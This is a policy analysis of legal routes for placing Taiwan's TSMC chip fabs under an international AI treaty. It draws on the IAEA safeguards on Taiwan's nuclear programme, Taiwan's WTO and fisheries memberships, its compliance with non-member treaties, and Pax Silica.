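The mistake about the signature matters for an AI treaty because Taipei would have no earlier commitment to continue. Many governments still recognised Taipei when it accepted the NPT's duties, and it later promised to keep them. With an AI treaty, Taipei would have to take on new duties from outside.

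### Two three-party agreements

Several accounts confuse the agreements behind the inspections or misjudge why they exist. The IAEA's own documents settle most of the dates. (INFCIRC is its abbreviation for "information circular".)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 1955 | The United States and the ROC sign a nuclear cooperation agreement that gives the Americans inspection rights |
| 21 September 1964 | The two governments and the IAEA sign the first three-party agreement (INFCIRC/72) |
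| 13 October 1969 | A separate IAEA agreement on Taiwan's research reactor (INFCIRC/133) enters into force |
| 23 February 1971 | The IAEA's Board of Governors approves safeguards under a new three-party agreement |
| 25 October 1971 | The UN gives China's seat to Beijing |
| 6 December 1971 | The three parties sign the new agreement (INFCIRC/158), which replaces the one from 1964 |
| 9 December 1971 | The IAEA's Board recognises Beijing |

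Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964 on its web page *IAEA*, apparently confusing it with the agreement that preceded it. The IAEA Board approved INFCIRC/158 eight months before the UN vote in which Taiwan lost its seat. Glaser and Vitello correctly place the signing after that vote, but they present the agreement as a response to the loss of the seat. The agreement's text never mentions the NPT, although the Center for Nonproliferation Studies writes that Taiwan promised in it to keep to that treaty.

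INFCIRC/158 is an ordinary agreement with a member government, which the parties signed three days before the IAEA stopped treating that government as China's. Nobody designed it as a way to inspect a government that the agency did not recognise. Van Doren wrote a year later that the Board would clearly approve no further agreements with Taipei, including three-party ones. By 1972, therefore, American officials thought it impossible to negotiate from scratch the arrangement that Scher and colleagues want to imitate.

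### What INFCIRC/158 requires

The IAEA's *Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) gives the agreement in full. In its central promise, which is narrow, Taipei undertakes not to use any listed material, equipment or facility "in such a way as to further any military purpose". The United States makes the same promise about listed items that come to it from Taiwan. The IAEA undertakes to apply safeguards to ensure, as far as it can, that both promises are kept. These undertakings cover an item only while it is on the IAEA's list, called the inventory, so the rules for listing matter most.

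**Notification.** The two governments jointly tell the IAEA about each transfer from the United States to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of its arrival. They must state the composition and quantity of the material, or the type and capacity of the equipment, and name the sender and recipient. The agency then has 30 days to list the item or explain that it cannot safeguard the item. Because both governments report each transfer, Taipei could not hide one without American help.

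The inventory has three categories. The first contains the equipment and material that Taiwan has received, the plutonium it makes with them, and any other nuclear material it processes in them. The second contains any building while it holds something from the first, and the third contains material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards or for which it has suspended them. Safeguards therefore extend to material used in listed equipment. If Taiwan put uranium from another country into an American reactor, both the uranium and the resulting plutonium would come under safeguards. New plutonium counts as listed as soon as it is produced, even if Taiwan has not reported it yet. If Taiwan and the IAEA disagree about the amount, the IAEA's figure applies until they agree.

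Taipei must notify the IAEA and get its agreement before moving listed items to a site that the agency has not accepted. Taipei may send them to another country only if the IAEA or a comparable system will safeguard them there.

The agreement adopts the IAEA's standard inspection procedures of the 1960s and leaves the details to separate arrangements with each government. Inspectors get legal privileges and immunities, and each party pays its own costs. The procedures apply to the listed items and do not give inspectors a general right to search the rest of the island for things Taipei never declared.

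If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the government to fix it immediately. If that fails, the agency can end its obligation to apply safeguards and use the penalties in its statute, such as demanding the return of supplied material. Another penalty, suspension from membership, can't apply to Taiwan because it is no longer a member.

The agreement also sends disputes to arbitration. If a party refuses to appoint its arbitrator, another party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The same rule would be valuable in a chip agreement, since Taipei cannot bring a case before the court.

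The 1955 agreement let the United States inspect what it supplied to Taiwan. INFCIRC/158 suspends that right for as long as the IAEA carries out the inspections. If the agency can no longer give assurance about an item, the item is automatically removed from the inventory and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The agency may also give the United States the information it needs to take over inspections.

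**Duration.** The agreement lasts as long as the American cooperation agreement with Taiwan, but any party can leave on six months' notice. If one does, safeguards continue on plutonium that Taiwan has already produced. The definitions extend the agreement to any "new superseding agreement for cooperation". Van Doren explained that, because of this wording, the three-party agreement automatically covered the cooperation agreement as amended in early 1972, without anyone having to ask the Board. The wording presumably also covers the 2014 agreement between the two sides' unofficial embassies.

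### How the inspections survived

In October 1972, ten months after the IAEA recognised Beijing, its inspectors visited the research reactor that Canada was supplying to Taiwan. They went at Canada's request, according to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The agency's lawyers reasoned that its staff had to carry out the existing safeguards agreements because these were still valid. This account comes from a secret telegram by the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972). The embassy followed the matter closely because Romania had proposed the resolution recognising Beijing.

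The Romanians considered the visit a clear violation of that resolution. Beijing's ambassador in Vienna had also demanded that the agency end all contact with Taipei, including inspections, before China would deal with the agency. But China did not seem interested in joining, and the embassy advised against raising the matter at the Board's next meeting unless Beijing asked. It suggested complaining privately to the director general instead.

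Van Doren said the IAEA's staff worked discreetly, and he did not know how long they could continue. He was sure that Beijing would insist on ending the inspections if it joined the agency. China joined in 1984 and the inspections continued, which is encouraging for anyone designing a chip agreement. Beijing probably tolerated them because it did not want a nuclear-armed Taiwan and gained more from the inspections than it lost by compromising on principle. The agency also made them easier to accept by calling the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports.

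If the agency had been forced out, the United States could have used its own inspection rights. Canada had none, and Van Doren thought it could not negotiate any because it no longer recognised the ROC. The Canadian reactor, the best source of plutonium on the island, therefore had the weakest protection.

Other suppliers could later use the American arrangement. According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007), a collection of declassified records, the IAEA told West German officials in 1980 that German exports to Taiwan could go onto the three-party inventory. The United States required that it and Taiwan approve each addition and that Taiwan's existing promises apply to the added items. The German reply is not public. A chip agreement would need a similar way to include other suppliers, because much of TSMC's equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan.

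### The secret weapons programme

Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons because it felt acutely vulnerable, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). China tested its first bomb in 1964, and after President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, officials in Taipei had good reason to wonder how long American protection would last.

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Reactors produce plutonium inside their fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically once the fuel is spent. The Canadian reactor was at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), and India used the same model to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. In November 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could supply two weapons a year. The Romanian telegram's figure of 10 to 15 kg of plutonium fits this estimate fairly well, since the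 IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kg. The CIA believed that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a weapon but doubted that it would actually do so.

Taiwan had no reprocessing plant, but in 1972 a German company was negotiating to supply parts for one. Van Doren could see no economic reason for the plant, because Taiwan's power reactors would have no fuel to reprocess until 1978. He also noticed that, under the three-party agreement, inspectors could safeguard a plant that contained no American equipment only while it was handling material already under the agreement. Taiwan could have run other fuel through it between those batches without inspection.

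A year later Taiwan's foreign minister assured an American team that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. But by the summer of 1976 American embassies were reporting new talks with European companies, and the head of IAEA safeguards, Rudolf Rometsch, had found signs of secret reprocessing work at INER. Under American pressure, Taipei promised in September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Within four months the State Department learned that INER was in contact with a Dutch firm about the same technology.

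The most serious discovery came in early 1977, when an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover. Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal it from the IAEA, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Staff could have used the exit to remove spent fuel unseen. The inspectors found no proof that anyone had, and they blamed Taiwan's poor cooperation more than the safeguards.

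Washington now demanded far more than the IAEA could have. It wanted Taiwan to:

- put all present and future nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States;
- suspend the research reactor and send all its plutonium to America;
- end work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water;
- avoid any activity that Washington judged useful for a bomb.

Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in that April. INER closed its "hot lab", where staff could have separated small amounts of plutonium, and stopped the reactor. The stated reason was "routine maintenance", which only a few INER officials knew was a cover story.

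In 1978 another American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at the Chungshan Institute, a military research centre. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He then promised again that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

He could hardly refuse, because the United States supplied most of Taiwan's nuclear technology and protected the island from invasion. American officials had warned in 1973 that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The military protection became less certain when the United States broke off diplomatic relations, and in January 1979 a senior Taiwanese official told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer".

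The reactor restarted and remained a problem for another decade. In June 1982 the two sides agreed to ship all its spent fuel to the United States. In a State Department memo, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, Negroponte (1986) reported that the reactor was still discharging 180 fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage, but he judged the safeguards adequate. The two sides had also agreed in the late 1970s to convert the reactor to a less dangerous fuel. Officials were still writing memos about the conversion in December 1987, according to a list of declassified records from ISCAP (2014), a US government panel.

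In January 1988, less than two years after that memo, the CIA secretly moved Colonel Chang Hsien-yi and his family to the United States. Chang was INER's deputy director and had been informing the CIA about the institute's work. President Chiang died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. David Albright, who co-wrote a study of the programme, told KVIA that Chang had given Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny.

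American officials then visited INER and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. The cell violated Taiwan's earlier promises. According to Burr, Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the cell and shut down the reactor, and that Lee sign another pledge. The Diplomat reported that Taiwan handed over the reactor's heavy water and that American concerns had faded by the end of the year.

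Taiwan never built a bomb, but the IAEA's inspections were not solely responsible for that success. They produced warning signs in 1976 and 1977, American teams with much wider access followed these up, and it took an informant to expose the last stage. Taipei's promises had little effect by themselves. Besides ratifying the NPT, it gave four assurances in the 1970s, and the work continued. A declaration of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would therefore be the weakest part of their plan, whatever its legal force.

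### The 1998 letters

Nuclear inspectors had trouble finding sites that governments had not declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information, access to more places at short notice and the right to take environmental samples. Governments normally sign it as a formal treaty, but Taiwan accepted the same measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator and the IAEA. The Nuclear Safety Commission points out that Taiwan did this earlier than most of the agency's members. But the Center for Nonproliferation Studies left the entry for the Additional Protocol blank in its 2013 table of Taiwan's commitments, probably because an exchange of letters does not count as joining.

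The new methods soon produced evidence that the old ones had missed. In November 2004 Taiwanese officials told American diplomats that environmental samples suggested possible nuclear activities in the 1980s, according to a leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004). INER had been unable to explain the results to the IAEA, partly because some of the people who knew the answers had died. The IAEA could not finish its evaluation of Taiwan's nuclear history without an explanation.

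Nuclear work leaves particles that a laboratory can identify decades later. Chip inspectors would have no equivalent method, because a stolen processor leaves no trace in the fab except a gap in the records. If those records were false, a later inspector might never discover the theft.

Taiwan gets less from the arrangement than an IAEA member would. It keeps a nuclear expert in Vienna to work with the agency and accepts unannounced inspections. But when Glaser and Vitello wrote in 2015, it could not access the agency's database on nuclear smuggling or request an expert review of security at its plants. Taipei might reasonably want better terms for opening TSMC's fabs to inspectors.

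### What carries over to chips

Many of the legal provisions would suit chips well. The most useful is probably the rule that anything produced by listed equipment is automatically listed too. Under a similar rule, every AI die from a registered lithography machine would be under safeguards as soon as it existed, whether or not TSMC had reported it. Joint notification, the IAEA's right to use its own figures during a dispute, and arbitration would also transfer easily. The 1998 letters are a good precedent for strengthening inspections without asking Taipei to sign a treaty.

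American leverage would be much harder to reproduce. In the 1970s Washington could threaten to stop nuclear cooperation without much harm to itself, while Taiwan needed American fuel and protection. The United States could still stop TSMC's production by cutting off equipment and service, but American companies would then lose most of their supply of AI chips, so Taipei would find the threat less believable.

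Beijing would also have less reason to trust the Americans as enforcers of an AI treaty than it had with nuclear inspections. Neither government wanted Taiwan to have nuclear weapons, so China could leave the matter to Washington and take no part in the agreement. But chips diverted from TSMC might well end up with American companies. If the treaty's inspectors had to leave and the right to inspect passed to the United States alone, as it would under INFCIRC/158, Beijing would probably consider the safeguards ended.

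Inspecting TSMC would also take far more work than inspecting Taiwan's nuclear program did. Taiwan never had more than six power reactors, and its research reactor discharged 180 fuel rods a year. At 2026 rates, TSMC makes 180 H100-equivalents about every three minutes. Taiwan used its nuclear fuel at home, so inspectors rarely had to follow anything abroad, whereas TSMC sells nearly all its chips to foreign customers. Taiwan's record with other sensitive exports is mixed. Glaser and Vitello cite several cases of Taiwanese companies and citizens smuggling goods useful for weapons to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

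Inspecting chips in Taiwan would be easier than inspecting its nuclear programme in one respect, because inspectors would be more likely to face a dishonest customer or employee than a government hiding its own programme. Taiwan's government wanted a nuclear weapon because it feared for the island's survival, and it used a state institute to deceive the nuclear inspectors. It has no known project to build superintelligence, and it might help chip inspectors catch anyone who cheated.

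The timing is the hardest thing to copy. The nuclear inspections survived because the parties had signed their agreement before the IAEA recognised Beijing, and because its wording let them renew the American part without a new vote. Even the 1998 letters added to an existing agreement. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to create the first agreement with Beijing taking part in the talks and able to refuse.

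## Other ways Taiwan has joined or followed international rules

Taiwan has belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2002, and it takes part in the body that decides how much tuna each fleet may catch in the western Pacific. China is a member of both. In each case, negotiators described Taiwan without calling it a state. Finding a description was easier than gaining admission. The one Taiwan used to enter the WTO had been in the world's trade rules since 1947, but Taiwan still waited twelve years to join. In other cases, Taiwan has followed a treaty's rules without having a seat.

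### The World Trade Organization

Article XXXIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, let states join and also let a government join on behalf of a "separate customs territory" that had full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan applied on 1 January 1990 as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" (Qin, 1992, *GATT Membership for Taiwan*). The name lists the main islands Taipei governs and makes no claim to the mainland or to statehood.

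Beijing still objected, arguing that Taiwan could enter only as a customs territory of China, with Beijing's approval and after China had regained its own place in GATT. The application did not reach GATT's Council for more than two and a half years.

Beijing had a reason to compromise, because the working party examining its own GATT application had almost stopped work after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. According to SUNS (1992), a news service that covers trade negotiations in Geneva, Beijing got its own talks moving again in return for letting GATT consider Taiwan.

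The Council's chairman, Balkrishan Zutshi of India, announced the terms for considering Taiwan's application in September 1992. Members would call the applicant "Chinese Taipei", and its officials could attend as observers under titles that implied nothing about sovereignty. The Council would adopt China's terms of entry before it examined the report on Taiwan's, as an Irish minister later explained to parliament (Oireachtas, 1994). SUNS reported that Zutshi also publicly stated Beijing's reading of Resolution 2758, saying everyone acknowledged that there was only one China, as the UN had decided in 1971.

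The agreed order made Taiwan's entry depend on how fast China negotiated. VOA (2002) reported that Taiwan had qualified long before it was admitted. WTO ministers meeting in Doha approved China on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan the next day. They did not vote on Taiwan because no member objected, according to Dawn's *Taiwan's membership approved by WTO* (2001). Taiwan then deposited its ratification with the WTO itself, according to the WTO's notice on the *Protocol of Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* (2001), so the UN Secretariat could not refuse it. Taiwan became a member on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China.

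Taiwan accepted the same WTO rules as other members, cut its tariffs and opened its rice market to imports. The WTO reviews Taiwan's trade policy every few years, and Taiwan and other members can bring cases against each other. In 2010 Taiwan, the United States and Japan won a case against European tariffs on electronics.

Beijing has continued to resist Taiwan's participation in the WTO in limited ways. An argument over how to describe Taiwan's government offices delayed its entry into the WTO's agreement on public procurement until 2009. In 2023, Beijing challenged Taiwan's ban on about 2,500 mainland products through an investigation under Chinese law, rather than a WTO case in which the two would have appeared as equals. It then withdrew tariff cuts on 12 Taiwanese chemicals. WTO membership gave Taiwan enforceable rights against most of the world, but it has hardly changed how Beijing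 handles disputes with Taipei.

### Tuna fishing and the "fishing entity"

Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets. A catch limit that left out its boats would have been close to useless, so negotiators had a strong reason to include Taiwan. The UN's 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross borders applies to "other fishing entities" whose boats fish on the high seas, a phrase its drafters wrote with Taiwan in mind.

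The 2000 treaty that created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission set out a procedure for fishing entities to take part. Under Annex I, a fishing entity can agree to be bound by the treaty's regime by sending the depositary a written instrument. The agreement takes effect after thirty days, and the entity can withdraw with a year's notice. It must obey the same rules as the parties and takes part in the commission's decisions. Disputes that involve it go to binding arbitration if either side asks. The annex states that these provisions are solely for the purposes of the treaty, which helped governments that did not want to set a precedent on recognition.

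New Zealand is the depositary, so Taiwan again did not have to go through the UN. Taiwan delivered its instrument in November 2004, the same month China joined. China had taken part in the negotiations and accepted the arrangement on condition that Taiwan used the name Chinese Taipei.

Satellite trackers and onboard observers check where the boats go and what they catch. Members can also board each other's vessels on the high seas, but the 2006 boarding rules apply between a treaty party and Taiwan, as a fishing entity, only if that party tells the commission it agrees. China can therefore decline to exchange inspections with Taiwan without stopping Australia or the United States from doing so.

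The southern bluefin tuna commission's 1993 treaty was open only to states, and amending it would have been slow. So in 2001 the members created an "Extended Commission" that does nearly all the same work and admits fishing entities. Its decisions automatically become those of the original commission unless the original commission decides otherwise. Taiwan joined by exchange of letters in 2002 as the "Fishing Entity of Taiwan". China is not a member, which is probably why the name doesn't include "Chinese".

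Taiwan's fleet matters just as much to fish stocks in the Indian Ocean, but Taiwan is not a member of the tuna commission there. The commission is part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and its membership rules do not allow a fishing entity to join. Taiwanese specialists have attended as invited experts. The contrast is good evidence that other countries' need for Taiwan is not enough to get it admitted.

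These bodies can also punish Taiwan. In 2005 the Atlantic tuna commission, where Taiwan is a cooperating non-member, cut Taiwan's quota for bigeye tuna by more than two-thirds after boats disguised where they caught their fish. Taiwan scrapped many vessels. In 2015 the European Union threatened to stop buying Taiwanese fish because of illegal fishing, and it lifted the warning in 2019 after Taiwan passed a stricter law with higher fines. Taiwan's promise to follow the rules did not prevent cheating in either case, but the threat of losing fish or customers got its government to act.

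### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, electronics factories in Taiwan and elsewhere washed circuit boards in one of them, a solvent called CFC-113. Taiwan could not join, because the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, and Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with outsiders in stages:

1. From 1990, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties.
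2. From 1993, they had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and stop importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators.
3. By 1994, they had to decide whether to ban goods that non-parties had made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the product.

The last stage was the main threat to Taiwan's electronics exports. A ban on goods made with CFC-113 could have covered any computer whose circuit boards had been washed in the solvent, even though the computer itself contained none.

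Article 4 also let the parties exempt a state that had not joined, if their meeting found it in full compliance and it had submitted data to show this. Several countries that were late to ratify used the exemption. However, the exemption is written for a "State", and the parties' decisions do not appear to name Taiwan as compliant.

Taiwan complied with the Montreal Protocol without that finding. It followed the timetable for developed countries, which was stricter than the one for many economies at its stage of development, and ended its use of new CFCs by 1996. No international body had the authority to check this in Taiwan, though exporting countries had records of what they sold there. Beijing joined the protocol in 1991 and had little to oppose, since Taipei was not asking to join.

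The parties never imposed the feared ban, concluding in 1993 that restricting goods made with the chemicals was not feasible, partly because customs officers cannot tell from a circuit board how a factory cleaned it. Taiwan's behaviour cannot be credited to the treaty alone, because the United States was already taxing imports made with CFCs and from 1993 required warning labels on them. Even without the treaty, Taiwan's factories would have had to change solvents to keep their American customers.

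This is still the best precedent for fair treatment of a non-party that follows a treaty's rules. The MIRI draft puts the same kind of trade pressure on non-parties but has no general exemption for those that comply.

### The human rights covenants

In 2009, Taiwan's legislature passed an act giving domestic legal status to the rights provisions of the two UN human rights covenants. The UN then refused Taiwan's ratification of the covenants, but the act still took effect on 10 December that year. Agencies had two years to bring their laws and practices into line with those provisions. They found more than 200 that needed attention, and many were still unchanged when the deadline passed.

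A UN committee normally reviews each party's record. Taiwan could not get such a review, so it invited foreign experts to Taipei to conduct one. Ten came in early 2013, including Manfred Nowak, a former UN investigator on torture. They questioned officials, heard from campaigners and published recommendations. One was to stop executions, but Taiwan executed six people seven weeks later.

The reviews have continued, and Taiwanese judges cite the covenants in their rulings. In 2024 the Constitutional Court narrowed the use of the death penalty, but the government carried out another execution in January 2025. Domestic law has had some effect, but Taiwan chooses its own reviewers, no other government has a legal right to demand compliance, and the legislature could repeal the act.

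Beijing did not try to stop any of this, and could not have. It had already acted internationally in 2001, when it ratified the covenant on economic and social rights and declared Taipei's 1967 signature void, as it had done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A domestic law on AI chips could similarly require TSMC to keep records and admit inspectors, and Taiwanese courts could punish the company if it refused. The law would do less to reassure Beijing and Washington, because Taiwan's government would be inviting the inspectors itself and could ignore them.

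### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 with China as an original party, restricts trade with outsiders and makes no allowance for those who want to comply. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies states that Taiwan cannot join the convention or the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemicals and biological materials. Taiwan says it follows the convention's aims.

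The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Its rules on trade with states outside it differ for each:

| Chemicals | Trade with states outside the convention |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as nerve agents | Ban |
| Schedule 2, mostly ingredients with some industrial uses | Ban since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3, ingredients with large industrial uses | Allowed with a certificate on the final use and user |

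The Schedule 2 ban affects ordinary business because the list includes a flame retardant and an ingredient of some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosphorus oxychloride, which some chipmakers use to add phosphorus to silicon. A Taiwanese buyer can still get it, but the exporting country must first obtain written assurances.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants in member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections of a non-member that volunteers for them, so Taiwan cannot earn the kind of exemption that the Montreal Protocol offered. The convention covers Hong Kong's plants as part of China. Taipei could not accept that arrangement, because Beijing would then represent Taiwan's factories and receive the inspectors' requests.

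The cost to Taiwan has probably been modest, because companies can often buy a substitute chemical, a weak mixture that falls below the convention's thresholds, or the finished product. Nobody has fixed the problem, perhaps because Taiwan's chemical industry can cope and the convention's members can do without its output of these substances. A treaty that cut off TSMC would cost its own members far more, so they would have a much stronger reason to find a solution.

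### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest current example involving AI. The United States launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, including chips, minerals and energy. China is not a member. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior American official, said afterwards that Taiwan "was at the table" and had made essential contributions. But Taiwan did not sign the founding declaration.

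Taiwan endorsed the Pax Silica declaration separately. On 27 January 2026, during an economic dialogue in Virginia, the two sides' unofficial embassies signed a joint statement agreeing to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to cooperate "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". The journalist Sean Lin (2026) pointed out in *Lai* that the statement did not mention whether Taiwan would sign the declaration. Helberg had said in December that signing would depend on both sides agreeing on a suitable text.

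Taiwan had used this method before, in 2016, when it issued its own statement of support for a joint declaration on exports of armed drones. The American Institute in Taiwan praised the statement in *AIT Welcomes Taiwan's Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*.

Governments commit to little in the *Pax Silica Declaration*. They "encourage", "believe" and "seek", but accept no duty that another government could enforce. They recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology, with each applying its own policies. The declaration appoints no inspectors and sets no limits on chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Taiwan's firm promises on AI chips are in its trade agreement with the United States, so signing Pax Silica would add little to Taiwan's obligations.

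The initiative has grown quickly without Taiwan's signature. The Stimson Center reported that 14 governments had signed by April, and the State Department counted 24 after a summit in June, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). Taiwan sent a deputy minister to that summit as a "non-signatory participant". The United States used the summit to announce PaxPass, a $50 million platform that will verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Such a platform could be useful to a treaty that tracks chips, but the purpose of PaxPass is to move goods faster.

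On 15 November the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration, which describes protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. Taiwan is not on the list of signatories printed with the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Its absence alone does not settle its status in Pax Silica, because most members did not sign either. But Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* still described Taiwan as a "participating non-signatory" in September, and there was no sign by early December that this had changed.

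Taiwan, the world's most important maker of AI chips, has not signed the declaration or become a formal member of the AI chip group, even though Beijing has no vote in it. Legal obstacles do not explain this. A political declaration needs no depositary or ratification, and Taiwan signed an American-backed declaration on the future of the internet in 2022, Taipei Times (2022) reported. Washington may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing in a year of three summits between Trump and Xi, or other members may not have wanted Taiwan's name beside theirs. No government has given a full explanation.

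Beijing attacks Pax Silica as a whole. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called it an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. The article did not mention Taiwan, so Taipei's low profile may have spared it some criticism. In July 2026 Xi launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, the State Department then drafted a letter warning governments that they could not belong to both. If Washington enforces that choice, Pax Silica will be a poor starting point for an AI treaty, which would need China as a member.

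### What separated the successes from the failures

Taiwan has joined international bodies alongside China only where Beijing agreed. The southern bluefin tuna commission did not need Beijing's consent because China was not a member, but an AI treaty cannot leave China out. Taiwan needed no consent to follow the Montreal Protocol or the human rights covenants without being a party, but it got no vote and no international inspectors. Without inspectors, its promises would be of little use in a treaty that depends on counting chips.

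Beijing agreed to include Taiwan when it still wanted something from the negotiation. China was outside GATT and needed its own application to advance, and it was helping to write the Pacific fisheries treaty when the drafters settled Taiwan's place. Once China belongs to a body, it has little reason to reopen the rules for Taiwan's benefit. China was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention from the day it took effect, and the convention had no provision for Taiwan. The drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to settle Taiwan's place before China joined.

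The names that worked describe something Taiwan does. Taiwan plainly collects its own customs duties and sends out its own fishing boats, and Beijing could admit either fact without admitting that Taiwan is a state. The same is true of running chip factories. But a good name makes agreement easier only once Beijing wants an agreement, as Taiwan's long wait to join the WTO showed.

Other members' interest in including Taiwan has had less influence than one might expect. It helped Taiwan in the Pacific, where the fishing rules would have failed without Taiwan's boats, but not in the Indian Ocean. It has also got Taiwan into Pax Silica meetings, though Taiwan is not listed as a member.

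Whether Taiwan has joined a treaty also closely matches who the depositary is. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the covenants, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Taiwan is outside all of them. For the WTO and the Pacific fisheries treaty, Taiwan could deliver its documents to someone else. This is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and because governments that want to include Taiwan will choose a depositary who can accept its documents.

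| Case | Legal device | What Taiwan undertook | Who checks | Beijing's reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Membership as a "separate customs territory" | WTO trade rules and lower tariffs | WTO reviews; other members through disputes | Objected, then agreed if China entered first | Full member since 2002, after a 12-year wait |
| Western Pacific fisheries | Written instrument from a "fishing entity" | The same catch and reporting rules as parties | Observers, satellite tracking, boarding by governments that opt in | Agreed to the name Chinese Taipei | Takes part in decisions since 2004 |
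| Montreal Protocol | Voluntary compliance | Phase-out on the developed countries' timetable | No international body in Taiwan | Little to oppose | Complied; the feared ban on electronics never came |
| Human rights covenants | Domestic law | Covenant rights in Taiwanese law | Taiwanese courts and invited experts | Declared Taipei's signature void | Partial compliance; no standing at the UN |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | General promise to follow the rules | Nobody from the convention | Opposes membership as a state | No inspections; limits on chemical trade |
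| Pax Silica | Joint statement with the United States | Support for non-binding principles | Nobody | Attacks the whole initiative | Takes part without signing |

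## Which arrangement could bind Taiwan, and who would accept it

Earlier treaties suggest five ways to put TSMC's factories under an AI treaty. Taipei could issue a declaration by itself, or sign a three-party agreement with Washington and the treaty body. The treaty could include a clause that lets Taiwan join as an "entity". Beijing could sign for Taiwan as part of China. TSMC could also sign a contract with the treaty body, and Washington would enforce it through US export law.

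| Arrangement | Who promises, and to whom | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Taipei, to any government that relies on it | Inspectors whom Taipei invites | Loss of trust, and perhaps of supplies |
| Three-party agreement | Taipei and Washington, to each other and the treaty body | The treaty body | A deadline to fix it, then a stop to shipments |
| Entity clause | Taipei, to all the parties | The treaty body | The same penalties as for a party |
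| Beijing's signature | Beijing, to the other parties | The treaty body, by arrangement with Beijing | Beijing is responsible |
| TSMC contract | TSMC, to the treaty body | The treaty body or auditors it hires | Damages and refusal of American licences |

Each arrangement would also require different concessions from the three governments.

| Arrangement | Taipei concedes | Beijing concedes | Washington concedes |
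|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Access to its fabs, with no guarantee of supplies | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Three-party agreement | Inspections and possible output limits | The treaty body may sign with Taipei | Checks on where its Taiwanese chips go |
| Entity clause | A name that avoids statehood | A place for Taiwan in the treaty | Some of its influence over TSMC |
| Beijing's signature | Beijing's authority over its factories | Responsibility for fabs it cannot enter | Its neutrality on who owns Taiwan |
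| TSMC contract | Inspections under a deal it did not make | Reliance on American enforcement | Use of its export law to limit its own companies |

Taipei would reject any treaty that Beijing signed on its behalf. But Beijing could use the same legal power to limit where the treaty applies. When it joins a treaty, it often declares that the treaty will not apply to Hong Kong until Beijing gives notice. It could also declare that the treaty body will make separate arrangements for the factories on Taiwan. Beijing could then say it had authorised those arrangements, and Taipei could deny this because it would not have signed anything saying that Beijing had authorised them.

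A declaration would be the quickest option, because Taipei could issue one while the treaty was still being negotiated. But it would not oblige anyone to keep supplying TSMC, and Beijing would want more than a declaration because Taipei has broken its nuclear promises.

A contract with TSMC would avoid the question of recognition, since international organisations routinely sign contracts with companies. But it could not work without the cooperation of Taiwan's government, which owns about 6% of TSMC. Chinese citizens need permission to enter Taiwan. Taiwan also treats chipmaking at 14 nm and below as a core technology, and anyone who steals trade secrets about it for China faces up to 12 years in prison. TSMC would be very unlikely to share production data that could reach the Chinese government without Taiwan's approval.

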